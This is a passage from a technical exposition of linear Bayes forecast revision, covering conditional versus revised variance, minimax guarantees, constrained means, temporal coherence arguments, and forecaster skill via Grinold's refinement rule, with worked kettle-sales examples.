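$$\text{Var}(r) = E\bigl[\text{Var}(r|g)\bigr] + \text{Var}\bigl(E(r|g)\bigr).$$

If the conditional mean is linear, the last term is the resolved variance, and subtracting it from $\text{Var}(r)$ leaves $E[\text{Var}(r|g)] = \text{Var}_g(r)$. The revised variance is therefore the conditional variance averaged over all possible forecasts. The conditional variance given the forecast actually received can be larger or smaller.

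The four-shop example shows the difference. With $a = b = 2$, $\theta$ has a prior mean of 0.5 and variance of 0.05. The number of yes answers has a mean of 2 and variance of 1.6, and its covariance with $\theta$ is 0.2. The weight is 0.2/1.6 = 0.125, and the revised variance is 0.05 − 0.2²/1.6 = 0.025. The full Bayesian answer is a beta distribution with parameters $2+y$ and $6-y$.

| Yes answers | Probability | Mean by either method | Conditional variance | Revised variance |
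|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.143 | 0.250 | 0.0208 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.229 | 0.375 | 0.0260 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.257 | 0.500 | 0.0278 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.229 | 0.625 | 0.0260 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.143 | 0.750 | 0.0208 | 0.025 |

The means agree in every row. The conditional variance never equals 0.025, although its average, weighted by the probabilities, is exactly 0.025.

Theorem 2.1 of *Generalised Bayes Linear Inference* states that if the posterior mean is linear in the data, the posterior mean and posterior variance both have the linear Bayes form. This is correct for the mean but not in general for the variance. The variance claim relies on the paper's earlier derivation of the adjusted variance, which averages the squared error over all possible data, whereas a posterior variance holds the data fixed. The paper also lists beta, Poisson–gamma and gamma–gamma models as cases where the formulas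 give the first two posterior moments, but for those models they give only the mean. The theorem would be true if it also required the conditional variance to be the same for every $g$.

The discrepancy is modest for the shops but can be much larger for counts. Suppose the planner's prior for the weekly rate of warranty claims is a gamma distribution with mean 4 and variance 4, and one week's count $y$ has a Poisson distribution around that rate. The formula gives a revised variance of 2 whatever the value of $y$, but the conditional variance is $(4+y)/4$, which is 1 after a week with no claims and 4 after a week with twelve. After twelve claims, when it matters most how high the rate might be, the planner who uses the formula will report half the true variance.

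Klebanov and colleagues define a second version of the variance that depends on the data. It treats the squared leftover error as another unknown and estimates it linearly from the forecasts. For the warranty claims, this recovers $(4+y)/4$ exactly. It does not help with the shops, because the variances in the table rise and then fall, and the best straight line through them is flat. This version also requires the planner to specify third moments.

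### What holds for every distribution

If the conditional mean is not linear, the revised variance is still an upper bound on the average conditional variance. Let $d(g) = E(r|g) - E_g(r)$ be the gap between the two means, and split the error of the linear estimate:

$$r - E_g(r) = \bigl[r - E(r|g)\bigr] + d(g).$$

The bracket is uncorrelated with every function of $g$, including $d(g)$, so the cross terms vanish and

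$$\text{Var}_g(r) = E\bigl[\text{Var}(r|g)\bigr] + E\bigl[d(g)\,d(g)^\top\bigr].$$

The last term can't be negative, and it is zero only when the conditional mean is linear. Goldstein calls the revised variance a strict upper bound, as does mogp-emulator's *Discussion*, part of the documentation for software that builds fast statistical substitutes for slow computer models. The average can still equal the bound, as it does for a joint normal distribution. The bound applies only to the average, so particular answers can leave a larger variance. For example, two yes answers out of four leave a variance of 0.0278, which is above the bound of 0.025.

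The linear rule also has the smallest worst-case expected squared error of any rule for turning forecasts into estimates, where the worst case is taken over all joint distributions with the planner's means, variances and covariances. For kettles, the linear rule's expected squared error depends only on those moments, so it is 20 under every such distribution. If the distribution is joint normal, the linear rule is the conditional mean, so any other rule has an expected squared error of at least 20. No rule can therefore guarantee an expected squared error below 20. The same argument works for any combination of several outcomes.

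Farnia and Tse (2016), in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, note this property of least-squares regression and show that it still holds when the opponent must match the exact distribution of the predictors. For the planner, this means that knowing the full distribution of the consultant's forecasts would not improve the guarantee. To improve it, the planner would need to know more about how forecasts and sales are related.

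The stated moments may be wrong. To allow for this, Nguyen, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Bayesian and Minimax Mean Square Error Estimation*, let an opponent alter the distributions of the outcome and the noise within a set distance of normal starting points. The best estimator against this opponent is still linear, but its weights are computed from the most damaging distributions the opponent can choose instead of from the original moments. The researchers acknowledge that, outside the normal case, it is generally unknown how much accuracy is lost by using only linear rules.

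*MMSE Bounds Under Kullback–Leibler Divergence Constraints on the Joint Input-Output Distribution* (Fauß, Dytso and Poor, 2020) measures departure from normality by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. For the kettles, the bound implies that if the true joint distribution is within 0.1 of the planner's normal one, the linear rule's expected squared error is at most about 35, and no other rule has a lower worst case. The linear rule can therefore still be useful when the distribution is somewhat non-normal, although even this small divergence could raise the expected squared error by three-quarters.

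### Curved relationships and wild forecasts

Formulas with good worst-case performance can still leave the prior mean and variance unchanged when a forecast is informative. Let $z$ have a standard normal distribution, let the forecast be $z$ and let the outcome be $z^2$. The forecast determines the outcome, but their covariance is $E(z^3) = 0$, so the formulas give the forecast zero weight. The revised mean stays at 1 and the revised variance at 2, while the conditional variance is zero. Electricity demand can behave similarly because it rises in both cold and hot weather. Over a whole year, a temperature forecast may have almost no correlation with demand and still be very informative about it.

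The remedy is to add $z^2$ to the data. The forecasts are now $g = (z, z^2)$, with

$$\text{Var}(g) = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{Cov}(r,g) = (0\;\;\;2), \qquad H^* = (0\;\;\;1).$$

The revised mean is $1 + (z^2 - 1) = z^2$ and the revised variance is zero. This requires no new observation, because $z^2$ can be calculated from $z$. The estimate has to be linear only in the quantities that the planner chooses to include, which may be squares, logarithms or indicators of whether a forecast exceeds some threshold. Klebanov and colleagues replace the data with a very large, possibly infinite, set of functions of the data, and show that the linear formula becomes exact with a suitable set.

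Each added function requires a mean, a variance and covariances. The variance of $z^2$ depends on the fourth moment of $z$, about which few people have firm opinions. A planner with a long record of forecasts and outcomes can estimate these numbers, but one who relies on judgement should probably add a curve only if there is a definite reason to expect it.

Heavy tails are harder to deal with. Suppose kettle sales have a normal prior, and in 99 per cent of months the consultant's noise is normal with a variance of 16. In the other 1 per cent the consultant blunders, perhaps by analysing the wrong market, and the noise is still normal but has a variance of 916. The overall variance is still 25, so the linear formulas give the same answers as before, but a full Bayesian update takes account of the possible blunder.

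| Forecast | Revised mean | Revised variance | Conditional mean | Conditional variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 108 | 20 | 108.6 | 14.5 |
| 150 | 140 | 20 | 105.7 | 118 |

For a forecast of 110, the linear formulas give nearly the right mean and a slightly too large variance. A forecast of 150 has a 98 per cent probability of being a blunder, so a sensible planner mostly disregards it and expects fewer sales than after a forecast of 110. The conditional variance exceeds the prior variance of 100 because the planner can't rule out that the forecast was sound. A linear rule can't behave like this, because it has to give every unit of surprise the same weight.

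Fauß and colleagues point out that a single outlier can cause an arbitrarily large error in any linear estimate. Their guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the error averaged over all forecasts and doesn't cover distributions with much heavier tails than the normal. Whenever forecasts can contain blunders, it is therefore necessary to compare each surprise with its prior variance, as Wooff recommends. Here a forecast of 150 is about 4.5 standard deviations from its expected value, which is far enough to justify calling the consultant before using the formula.

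### Answers outside the possible range

The formulas contain no information about which values are possible, so they can return a negative expected count or, as a later section shows, a probability above one. Astfalck and colleagues consider two outcomes that can't be negative, each with a prior mean of 1 and a variance of 0.54. After two high forecasts, the revised means are 1.68 and −1.17.

Their remedy is to move the revised means to the nearest point in the permitted set $C$, measuring distance with the revised variance:

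$$E_g^C(r) = \arg\min_{q \in C}\;\bigl(E_g(r) - q\bigr)^\top\,\text{Var}_g(r)^{-1}\,\bigl(E_g(r) - q\bigr).$$

In the example, this gives means of 2.02 and 0. The second mean rises from −1.17 to 0. The first rises by 0.34 because the two outcomes have a positive revised covariance, so a higher value of one makes a higher value of the other more plausible. Changing only the second mean would ignore that covariance. If more forecasts arrive later, the planner applies the ordinary formulas to the unconstrained means and moves only the final answer into $C$, so the order of the forecasts still doesn't matter.

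The variance needs a separate rule. Astfalck and colleagues measure how far the means moved along each principal axis of the revised variance. If the move along an axis is $z_i$ standard deviations, they multiply the variance along that axis by $1/(1+z_i^2)$. The idea is that a large correction should leave the planner more confident that the true value lies near the boundary. In the example the rule reduces the two variances from 0.38 and 0.42 to about 0.15 each. (The article prints 0.106 and 0.0154, which the rule doesn't produce.)

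The method has worked well in applications. Astfalck and colleagues used 366 runs of a tree-planting simulator to predict the area planted over time under two other policies. The area can't fall in this simulator, and imposing that restriction cut the root-mean-square error by 40 per cent for one policy and 10 per cent for the other. They also used a single day's reported COVID-19 deaths in English, Scottish and Northern Irish local authorities to estimate expected deaths there and in some authorities with missing counts. The ordinary formulas gave negative estimates for some areas.

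However, the corrected answers still don't form a coherent set of beliefs. If a quantity can't be negative and has an expectation of zero, it must be zero for certain, so its variance should also be zero. But the constrained method gives the second outcome a mean of zero and a positive variance. It is best to treat the result as a usable point estimate with a rough indication of error. A planner who must make decisions near the boundary needs a distribution that excludes negative values from the start.

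### Revising without a joint distribution

If the planner has specified only means and covariances, there is no conditional mean for the revised mean to equal or approximate, so using the formula requires another justification. The guarantee against an opponent is one, but it shows only that the rule is a prudent choice before the forecast arrives, not what the planner should believe afterward.

Goldstein argues that ordinary Bayesian updating has the same gap. In the betting account of probability, the conditional probability of high sales given a strong forecast is the price the planner would pay today for a bet on high sales that is refunded if the forecast is not strong. The planner's posterior probability is the price the planner will pay after seeing a strong forecast. Coherent betting at a single time does not require these prices to be equal. Goldstein compares the two judgements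 to those of Doctor Jekyll today and Mister Hyde tomorrow, each of whom may be consistent when he makes his judgement.

He connects them using de Finetti's squared-penalty definition of expectation. Let $E_t(r)$ be the expectation that the planner will actually state at a later time $t$, after receiving the forecast and any other information. The planner doesn't know $E_t(r)$ today and so can have beliefs about it.

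Goldstein defines the planner as having a sure preference for penalty $A$ over penalty $B$ at time $t$ if the planner knows today, as a matter of logic, that they will not strictly prefer $B$ to $A$ at time $t$. Under the temporal sure preference principle, a planner with such a preference should not strictly prefer $B$ to $A$ today.

Now let $F$ be any quantity whose value the planner will know by time $t$. At that time $F$ will just be a number, and the planner will have chosen $E_t(r)$ as the best number to face the squared penalty. The planner therefore knows today that the penalty $(r-F)^2$ will not look strictly better than $(r-E_t(r))^2$. By the principle, the planner must judge today that

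$$E\bigl[(r-E_t(r))^2\bigr] \le E\bigl[(r-F)^2\bigr].$$

This must hold for every such $F$. In particular, it holds for $F = E_t(r) + c\,(g-E(g))$, whatever the constant $c$. If the error $S = r - E_t(r)$ were correlated with $g$, a small $c$ of the right sign would make the right-hand side smaller than the left, so $S$ and $g$ must be uncorrelated. Adding a constant to $E_t(r)$ shows in the same way that $S$ has mean zero, and rescaling $E_t(r)$ shows that $S$ is uncorrelated with it. It follows that $\text{Cov}(E_t(r),g) = \text{Cov}(r,g)$, so the best linear estimate of the planner's future opinion has the same weights as the best linear estimate of sales. This gives two relations:

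$$r = E_t(r) + S, \qquad E_t(r) = E_g(r) + R,$$

where $R$ and $S$ have mean zero and are uncorrelated with each other and with $g$.

The revised mean is therefore the planner's best linear prediction, made today, of what the planner will think later. The planner does not have to adopt it. For kettles, the prior variance of 100 splits into 80 for the linear revision and 20 for $R$ and $S$ together. If the planner expects conversations with shop managers to account for 5 of that 20, $R$ has variance 5 and $S$ has variance 15.

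Goldstein accepts that a judgement made today cannot bind the planner tomorrow, since new information or a better argument may turn up in the meantime. The principle therefore says that if the planner knows they will hold a preference in future, they should hold it now. Unexpected insights enter through $R$.

People who distrust their own future judgement raise a harder objection. A planner may know that the consultant is persuasive in person and will make the forecast seem better than it is. This planner could reasonably prefer the formula chosen today to their own opinion after the presentation, which violates the principle. Goldstein accepts such cases. He presents the principle as a weak condition that people will often find reasonable and can check against their own preferences, not as a requirement of rationality. *Posterior Belief Assessment* also calls it very weak, because people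 seldom know their future preferences for certain.

The conclusion is also weak, because the argument gives the revised mean a definite meaning without showing that it will be close to a careful opinion. In the example where the outcome is $z^2$ and the forecast is $z$, the planner's later opinion will be $z^2$ and the revised mean is 1. The difference, $R = z^2 - 1$, has mean zero and is uncorrelated with $z$, so it meets every condition of the argument. The result is stronger if the forecast is a category, because $R$ then has mean zero within every category. For numerical forecasts, the planner still needs some reason to think that the relationship between forecast and outcome is roughly linear.

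*Posterior Belief Assessment* applies the argument to an analyst who doesn't fully believe any single prior. The analyst runs several full Bayesian analyses with different priors, treats their posterior means as the forecasts $g$, and combines them linearly. The combination's expected squared error is no larger than that of the analyst's original analysis, whether the target is the true value or the analyst's own later judgement. The analyst still has to specify or simulate the covariances between the analyses and the truth.

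### Partially specified models

We can also justify the formulas by assuming exactly what they need. Triantafyllopoulos and Harrison (2008), in *Posterior mean and variance approximation for regression and time series problems*, define partially specified prior models, which have means and covariances but no full distribution. They assume that the leftover $r - H^*g$ has the same mean and variance whatever the value of $g$. The constant mean makes the revised mean exact, and the constant variance makes the revised variance exact.

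The assumption is stronger than linear Bayes estimation requires. Triantafyllopoulos and Harrison claim in a theorem that the linear rule is the Bayes linear estimate if and only if the assumption holds. The four shops are a counterexample, since the linear rule is the best estimate there even though the variance of the leftover changes with the number of yes answers. The theorem's proof assumes that the conditional mean is linear and then treats an average variance as the conditional variance. The same mistake appears in Theorem 2.1 of Astfalck and colleagues.

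One of their own examples also shows why the distinction matters. If sales and the forecast have a joint Student $t$ distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, the conditional mean is linear but the conditional variance grows as the forecast moves further from its expected value. With five degrees of freedom and the planner's usual moments, the variance of kettle sales is 15 after a forecast of 100, 19 after 110 and 51 after 130, while the revised variance is 20 in each case. Unlike in the example with blunders, an extreme forecast here is a sign of a volatile month, in which sales may be extreme too, so the planner should follow the forecast but be less certain.

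Triantafyllopoulos and Harrison extend their approach to let the variance respond. They multiply all the variances by an unknown scale $V$, with a prior estimate of 1 in this example, and revise $V$ using the squared surprise measured in prior variances, $\tau = (g-E(g))^2/\text{Var}(g)$. If the prior estimate of $V$ counts for as much as $\eta$ observations, the revised variance becomes

$$\frac{\eta + \tau}{\eta + 1}\,\text{Var}_g(r).$$

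For kettles with $\eta = 3$, a forecast of 110 gives a variance of 19 and a forecast of 130 gives 51, exactly as under the $t$ distribution. A forecast of 300 would give a variance of 1,615, or a standard deviation of 40, but the revised mean would still be 260. The extension makes the uncertainty more realistic but does not protect the mean from outliers.

They also tested a version for time series on 1,000 simulated pairs of series, comparing it with a full probability model that keeps its algebra convenient by requiring both series to follow the same kind of pattern. When one series had a slowly drifting level and the other was seasonal, the partially specified model had a mean squared forecast error of 7.9 on the seasonal series, the same as the model that had generated the data. The full model's error was 201. When both series had drifting levels, the partially specified model's error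 on the second series was 8.0 and the full model's was 8.6. The simulation deliberately violated the full model's assumptions, so it shows that a full distribution chosen mainly for convenient algebra can be the worse choice, not that partial models are better in general.

### When to use the substitute

A planner with a record of past forecasts can check most of the conditions. Plotting outcomes against forecasts shows whether the conditional mean is roughly linear. If it curves, the planner can add the square of the forecast, or another suitable function of it, to the data. Plotting squared errors against squared surprises shows whether one variance fits every forecast. If the squared errors rise with the squared surprises, the planner needs a variance that depends on the surprise, as in the extension by Triantafyllopoulos and Harrison. Without a record, the planner has to judge both questions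 from knowledge of how the forecasts are made.

The formulas suit decisions that depend mainly on expected values, such as how much raw material to order for the year. They are less suitable for decisions that depend on rare events. Suppose the planner stocks the revised mean plus a fixed margin and wants to run short in no more than 1 per cent of months. With a revised variance of 20, the margin needed is about 10 kettles under a normal distribution. If the planner assumes only the mean and variance, it is about 45, from Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large deviation in one direction. A planner who can't afford to hold 45 spare kettles has to assume something about the shape of the distribution.

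The planner should also avoid the formulas when a forecast is so surprising that it may be a mistake, or when they give an answer well outside the possible range. If only a few quantities are involved and the planner has a distribution that seems believable, a full update is better and usually easy to compute. With hundreds of linked products, the planner is unlikely to have such a distribution, and the linear formulas are a sensible default as long as someone checks any surprising forecasts before acting on the results.

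## Describing how good a forecast is

The formulas use only three quantities to describe a forecaster: the expected forecast, $E(g)$, its variance, $\text{Var}(g)$, and its covariance with the outcomes, $\text{Cov}(r,g)$. The forecaster's reputation, method and past successes affect the revision only by changing these quantities. Few people can judge a covariance directly, so it is easier to describe a forecaster by bias, scale and skill, and calculate the three quantities from those.

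### Bias, scale and skill

Bias is the difference between $E(g)$ and $E(r)$. Scale is the standard deviation of the forecast, $\text{SD}(g)$. Skill is the correlation $\rho$ between the forecast and the outcome. Together with the planner's own standard deviation for sales, they give the covariance:

$$\text{Cov}(r,g) = \rho\;\text{SD}(r)\;\text{SD}(g).$$

The kettle consultant has no bias, a scale of 11.2 and a skill of 0.894. For one outcome and one forecast, any skill between −1 and 1 is a possible belief, so a planner who describes a forecast by its bias, scale and skill can't accidentally produce a negative revised variance.

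As the earlier examples showed, a bias or an odd scale does no harm if the planner knows about it, but a bias of unknown size lowers the forecast's skill. Suppose the consultant is new, and the planner thinks the forecasts may run consistently high or low by an amount with mean zero and variance 50. The forecast variance becomes 100 + 50 + 25 = 175 while the covariance stays at 100, so $\rho^2$ drops from 0.8 to 0.57. In the first month the unknown bias acts like noise, but because it is the same every month, the planner can learn it from a run of errors and recover most of the lost skill.

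The planner must measure skill relative to the prior, because forecasts can track an outcome closely and still add nothing to what the planner already expects. Suppose kettle sales follow a seasonal pattern that the planner knows, with a variance of 300 over the year, plus unpredictable variation with a variance of 100. If a consultant reports the seasonal pattern plus noise with a variance of 25, the forecasts correlate 0.83 with sales. Once the planner subtracts the seasonal pattern from both the forecasts and sales, only noise is left in the forecasts, and their skill is zero.

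*Active Portfolio Management* (Grinold and Kahn, 1999), a textbook for quantitative investors, describes a man named Charlie who told his colleagues every morning that the market would go up that day. He was right two-thirds of the time, about as often as the market goes up, but nobody could learn anything from his forecast because it never varied.

### Noisy measurements and calibrated forecasts

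Two forecasts can have the same skill and still need different treatment. The kettle forecast in the earlier sections was a noisy measurement, $g = r + e$, with an error $e$ uncorrelated with sales. Now suppose another consultant's forecasts satisfy $r = g + e$, with an error uncorrelated with the forecast. These forecasts have a mean of 100 and a variance of 80, and the error has a variance of 20, so the variance of sales is still 100.

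| | Noisy measurement, $g = r + e$ | Calibrated forecast, $r = g + e$ |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the forecast | 125 | 80 |
| Covariance with sales | 100 | 80 |
| Weight on the surprise | 0.8 | 1 |
| Revised mean after a forecast of 110 | 108 | 110 |
| $\rho^2$ | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Revised variance | 20 | 20 |

In a noisy measurement the error is part of the forecast, so a high forecast is probably high partly because the error was high. The error supplies 25 of the 125 units of forecast variance, so the planner should attribute a fifth of any surprise to it and move the estimate by the other four-fifths. In a calibrated forecast the error is the part of sales that the consultant did not foresee. The forecast does not contain this error, so the planner does not need to discount the forecast. A forecast is calibrated when $E(g) = E(r)$ and $\text{Cov}(r,g) = \text{Var}(g)$, which makes the weight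 1.

A measurement and a calibrated forecast can contain the same information. If the first consultant moved every measurement a fifth of the way towards 100 before sending it, the result would be a calibrated forecast with a variance of 80. A calibrated forecast of 110 is equivalent to a measurement of 112.5, which is why it moves the planner further than a measurement of 110 would.

Surveys and meter readings are usually closer to noisy measurements. Predictions from a well-fitted regression are closer to calibrated forecasts, because least squares makes the errors uncorrelated with the predictions in the data used for fitting. A person's forecasts could be either or neither. A quick test is to compare the variances of past forecasts and outcomes. Calibrated forecasts have variance $\rho^2\,\text{Var}(r)$, so they can't vary more than the outcomes do. A better test is to regress past outcomes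 on past forecasts, with the prior mean subtracted from both. The slope should be near 1 for calibrated forecasts, and it would be 0.8 for the measurements in this example.

That regression is easy to run the wrong way round. In months when sales turn out to be 120, the measurements average 120 and the calibrated forecasts average only 116. The planner can use the calibrated forecasts, unlike the measurements, without adjusting them. But this comparison makes them look too close to average, and a manager who complains about that may push the consultant into exaggerating.

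Mistaking either kind of forecast for the other makes the estimate less accurate. Adopting the noisy measurement without shrinking it raises the expected squared error from 20 to 25. Shrinking a calibrated forecast by a fifth, as if it were a measurement, raises the error from 20 to 23.2. The second mistake is likely when a forecaster has already allowed for noise and the decision maker allows for it again.

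Calibration also depends on whose prior is used. If the planner knows the market better than the consultant and has a prior variance of only 25, the planner should give the same calibrated forecasts a weight of about 0.63, because the consultant allowed for more variation in sales than the planner expects. A noise variance of 25 describes the measuring process and does not change with the prior, so a measurement is often easier to pass from one decision maker to another than a calibrated forecast.

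Few forecasters are calibrated without help. *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023) analyses a year-long contest in which teams gave the probability that each of 100 assets would finish in each fifth of the ranking by return. Among the 38 teams that beat a benchmark of equal probabilities, events given more than about a 30 per cent chance happened less often than forecast, and events given very low chances happened more often. So even the more accurate teams' forecasts needed to be moved towards the benchmark.

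### The refinement rule

Putting $\text{Cov}(r,g) = \rho\,\text{SD}(r)\,\text{SD}(g)$ into the two formulas for one outcome and one forecast gives

$$E_g(r) - E(r) = \rho \times \text{SD}(r) \times \frac{g - E(g)}{\text{SD}(g)}, \qquad \text{Var}_g(r) = (1-\rho^2)\,\text{Var}(r).$$

The fraction is the standardised surprise, or score, which is the number of standard deviations by which the forecast differs from what the planner expected. It has no units, so the rule works for a forecast on any scale. A forecast of 110 has a score of 0.894 if it is the noisy measurement and 1.118 if it is the calibrated forecast. Multiplying each score by 0.894 and by 10 gives shifts of 8 and 10, as before.

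Richard Grinold published the rule for investors in 1994, in an article whose title begins "Alpha Is Volatility Times IC Times Score". Alpha is the return that an investor expects beyond the consensus, volatility is the standard deviation of the return, and IC is the information coefficient, the finance term for skill. Slides from MencheroPAC (2015) call the formula Grinold's rule. Grinold and Kahn base their treatment of forecasting on the rule and use the consensus return as the prior mean. They call the manager's information, such as an earnings estimate or a broker's recommendation, a raw forecast, and the resulting shift a refined forecast.

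Coin flips illustrate the rule. A stock's quarterly return is 1.5 per cent plus the sum of 81 independent flips, each worth +1 or −1, so its standard deviation is 9. The forecast is 2 plus the sum of 16 flips, so its standard deviation is 4. Three of these flips are among the 81 and the other 13 are noise, but the forecaster sees only the total. The covariance is 3, the number of shared flips, and the skill is 3/(9 × 4) = 0.083. When the forecast is one standard deviation, or 4 points, above its mean, on average three-sixteenths of that excess comes from the shared flips, so the expected return rises by 0.75 points.

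The rule also handles forecasts that are not numbers. Suppose someone predicts each month only whether the market will go up or down, and predicts "up" two-thirds of the time. Coding the predictions as +1 and −1 gives a mean of 1/3 and a standard deviation of 0.943, so "up" has a score of 0.707 and "down" a score of −1.414. Grinold and Kahn take an expected monthly return of 0.50 per cent, a standard deviation of 5.20 per cent and a skill of 0.075. The revised expectation is 0.78 per cent after "up" and −0.05 per cent after "down". A "down" prediction moves the expectation twice as far because it is half as common.

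Because the remaining variance depends on the square of the skill, weak forecasts hardly reduce uncertainty. Grinold and Kahn calculate that a skill of 0.10 reduces an annual volatility of 18 per cent to only 17.91 per cent. They advise investors who forecast returns not to adjust their estimates of risk. This suits finance, where competition keeps skill close to zero, but it would be bad advice for the kettle planner, because there the forecast reduces the standard deviation by more than half.

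The score in the rule compares a forecast with the same forecaster's usual range for that outcome. Investment managers often have hundreds of forecasts made on one day and standardise each against the others instead. Multiplying the resulting score by volatility can count volatility twice, because forecasts for volatile stocks may already vary more. Grinold and Kahn checked six commercial signals on about 1,200 large American stocks. For five signals, the forecasts varied more for more volatile stocks, and portfolios built without multiplying by volatility performed as well or better. For the sixth, which gave every stock in a sector the same forecast, multiplying by volatility helped. A planner who standardises this month's forecasts for twenty products against one another should make the same check.

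### A model for many forecasts

With many outcomes, the planner also needs the covariance of each forecast with every outcome and every other forecast. Hollyman and colleagues derive all of these from one skill per forecast and the planner's covariance matrix for the outcomes. They measure $r$ and $g$ as deviations from the prior mean and start with a model for a single forecast, which they credit to Grinold and Kahn:

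$$g = \rho^2 r + \rho\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\sigma z,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome and $z$ is noise with mean 0 and variance 1, uncorrelated with $r$. The forecast's variance is

$$\text{Var}(g) = \rho^4\sigma^2 + \rho^2(1-\rho^2)\sigma^2 = \rho^2\sigma^2,$$

and its covariance with the outcome is also $\rho^2\sigma^2$. The model therefore describes a calibrated forecast with skill $\rho$. For kettles it becomes $g = 0.8r + 4z$, which has a variance of 64 + 16 = 80.

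To extend the model, give each outcome $r_i$ its own forecast $g_i$ with skill $\rho_i$, and assume that the noise in each forecast is uncorrelated with every outcome. Then

$$\text{Cov}(r_j, g_i) = \rho_i^2\,\text{Cov}(r_j, r_i).$$

If the noise terms are also uncorrelated with each other, an assumption that the next section relaxes, two different forecasts have covariance

$$\text{Cov}(g_i, g_j) = \rho_i^2\rho_j^2\,\text{Cov}(r_i, r_j), \qquad i \ne j.$$

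Now let $D$ be the diagonal matrix with entries $\rho_i^2$, and let $N$ be the diagonal matrix with entries $\rho_i^2(1-\rho_i^2)\sigma_i^2$. In matrix form,

$$\text{Cov}(r,g) = \text{Var}(r)\,D, \qquad \text{Var}(g) = D\,\text{Var}(r)\,D + N.$$

For ten products with one calibrated forecast each, the planner now supplies 10 means, 55 variances and covariances, and 10 skills, or 75 numbers instead of 230. This reduction requires assuming that a toaster forecast is informative about kettles only through the information it provides about toasters.

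Hollyman and colleagues leave out $N$ when they write the covariance matrix of the forecasts. They correctly derive the correlation between two different forecasts as $\rho_i\rho_j$ times the correlation between the outcomes, but they also use this expression on the diagonal, where a forecast's correlation with itself has to be 1. Their diagonal entries are therefore $\rho_i^4\sigma_i^2$ instead of $\rho_i^2\sigma_i^2$.

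The omission matters a great deal. Take two outcomes with prior means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and two forecasts with skills of 0.6. Then

$$\text{Cov}(r,g) = \begin{pmatrix}0.36 & 0.18\\ 0.18 & 0.36\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{Var}(g) = \begin{pmatrix}0.36 & 0.065\\ 0.065 & 0.36\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the forecasts are 0.5 and 0, the revised means are about 0.470 and 0.165. Each forecast is calibrated on its own, but the revised mean of each outcome also depends on the forecast of the other. The forecast of 0 lowers the first mean slightly below 0.5, and the forecast of 0.5 raises the second above 0.

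Without $N$, the diagonal entries of $\text{Var}(g)$ fall from 0.36 to 0.13, and the revised means become 1.389 and 0. The matrices cancel, so every revised mean is $g_i/\rho_i^2$ and the revised variance is zero. The less skilful the forecast, the more this formula magnifies it. A forecast with a skill of 0.1 would be multiplied by 100 and then treated as certain. The noise term makes the planner cautious, and leaving it out amounts to assuming that the forecast is an exact, scaled-down copy of the outcome. The error may not have affected the paper's empirical results, because the algorithm uses standardised forecasts, whose variances are 1 by construction.

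### Estimating skill from a track record

A planner with past forecasts and outcomes can estimate bias from the average difference between the two and scale from the spread of the forecasts. To estimate skill, Hollyman and colleagues subtract the prior mean from each forecast and outcome, rescale both to a standard deviation of 1, and regress the outcomes on the forecasts. The slope is the sample correlation.

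Short records give imprecise estimates of skill. If 24 months of data show a correlation of 0.6, the usual 95 per cent interval for normally distributed data runs from about 0.26 to 0.81. Weak skill is far harder to detect, because the standard error of a correlation near zero is about $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ periods. A skill of 0.05 needs 1,600 months of data, or 133 years, to be two standard errors above zero.

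The records of similar forecasters can make up for some of this. Hollyman and colleagues assume that the skills for different series cluster around a common value, shrink that value towards zero, and let the data determine how far each estimate moves. For a single forecaster, this is another linear Bayes revision, with the true skill as the outcome and the sample correlation as a noisy measurement of it. Suppose comparable consultants have an average skill of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The sampling variance of a correlation based on 24 months is about 0.029, so the weight on this consultant's own record is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.029), or about 0.25, and the estimate shrinks from 0.6 to 0.45. With the same correlation over twenty years of monthly forecasts, it would shrink only to about 0.55.

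Grinold and Kahn shrink the estimated effect towards zero, as if most signals were worthless until the data showed otherwise. With an information coefficient of 0.10, they keep 26 per cent of the estimate after three years of monthly data and 71 per cent after twenty. With a coefficient of 0.05, they keep 8 per cent and 38 per cent over the same periods. This much shrinkage is harsh on a consultant with a real but short record, but sensible for an investor who has tried hundreds of signals and is looking at the best of them.

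The planner doesn't need to settle the exact skill before using a forecast. If the means and standard deviations are known and only $\rho$ is uncertain, the covariance is $E(\rho)\,\text{SD}(r)\,\text{SD}(g)$, so the revised mean depends only on the expected skill. Getting that expectation badly wrong is still costly. If the planner uses $\hat\rho$ when the true skill is $\rho$, the expected squared error is

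$$\bigl[1 - \rho^2 + (\hat\rho - \rho)^2\bigr]\,\text{Var}(r).$$

For a forecaster with positive skill, this is below the prior variance whenever $\hat\rho$ is between 0 and $2\rho$. A planner who understates the skill still gains from the forecast, but one who estimates it at more than twice its true value would do better to ignore the forecast.

*The M6 forecasting competition* shows how easily that can happen. The paper converts each team's probabilities into scores, applies the refinement rule with assumed skills of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, and sorts the submissions into fifths by the correlation they actually achieved. That correlation was −0.24 in the lowest fifth, 0.00 in the middle and 0.22 in the highest, so even 0.05 was probably too high for a typical submission. In the top fifth, portfolios built from the refined forecasts earned 3.3 units of return per unit of risk, against 2.5 for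 the portfolios that the teams had submitted. Refinement made the bottom fifth's forecasts more damaging, lowering the ratio from −1.4 to −3.2. Because the submissions were sorted by their results, no investor could have known in advance which ones would be in the top fifth.

A record also provides more evidence about a forecaster's skill when the forecasts are further from the baseline. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, compares the agents' squared errors on yes-or-no questions with those of market prices. An agent that repeats the market price scores zero on every question, so its record provides no evidence about its skill. By the benchmark's variance formula, an agent that correctly gives 60 per cent when the market gives 50 needs about 380 independent questions to show an advantage of two standard errors, while one that correctly gives 70 per cent needs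 about 85.

Investors gather evidence faster by looking across many stocks at once. *AlphaRJM* (2026), for example, calculates the correlation between forecasts and returns across stocks for each date, averages it over dates, and also reports this average divided by the correlation's standard deviation over dates. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* argues that this ratio is a better guide than the average to an investor's return per unit of risk, because skill that varies from month to month adds risk. The average is enough for revising an expectation, unless the planner can predict in which months skill will be high.

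### Judging skill without a record

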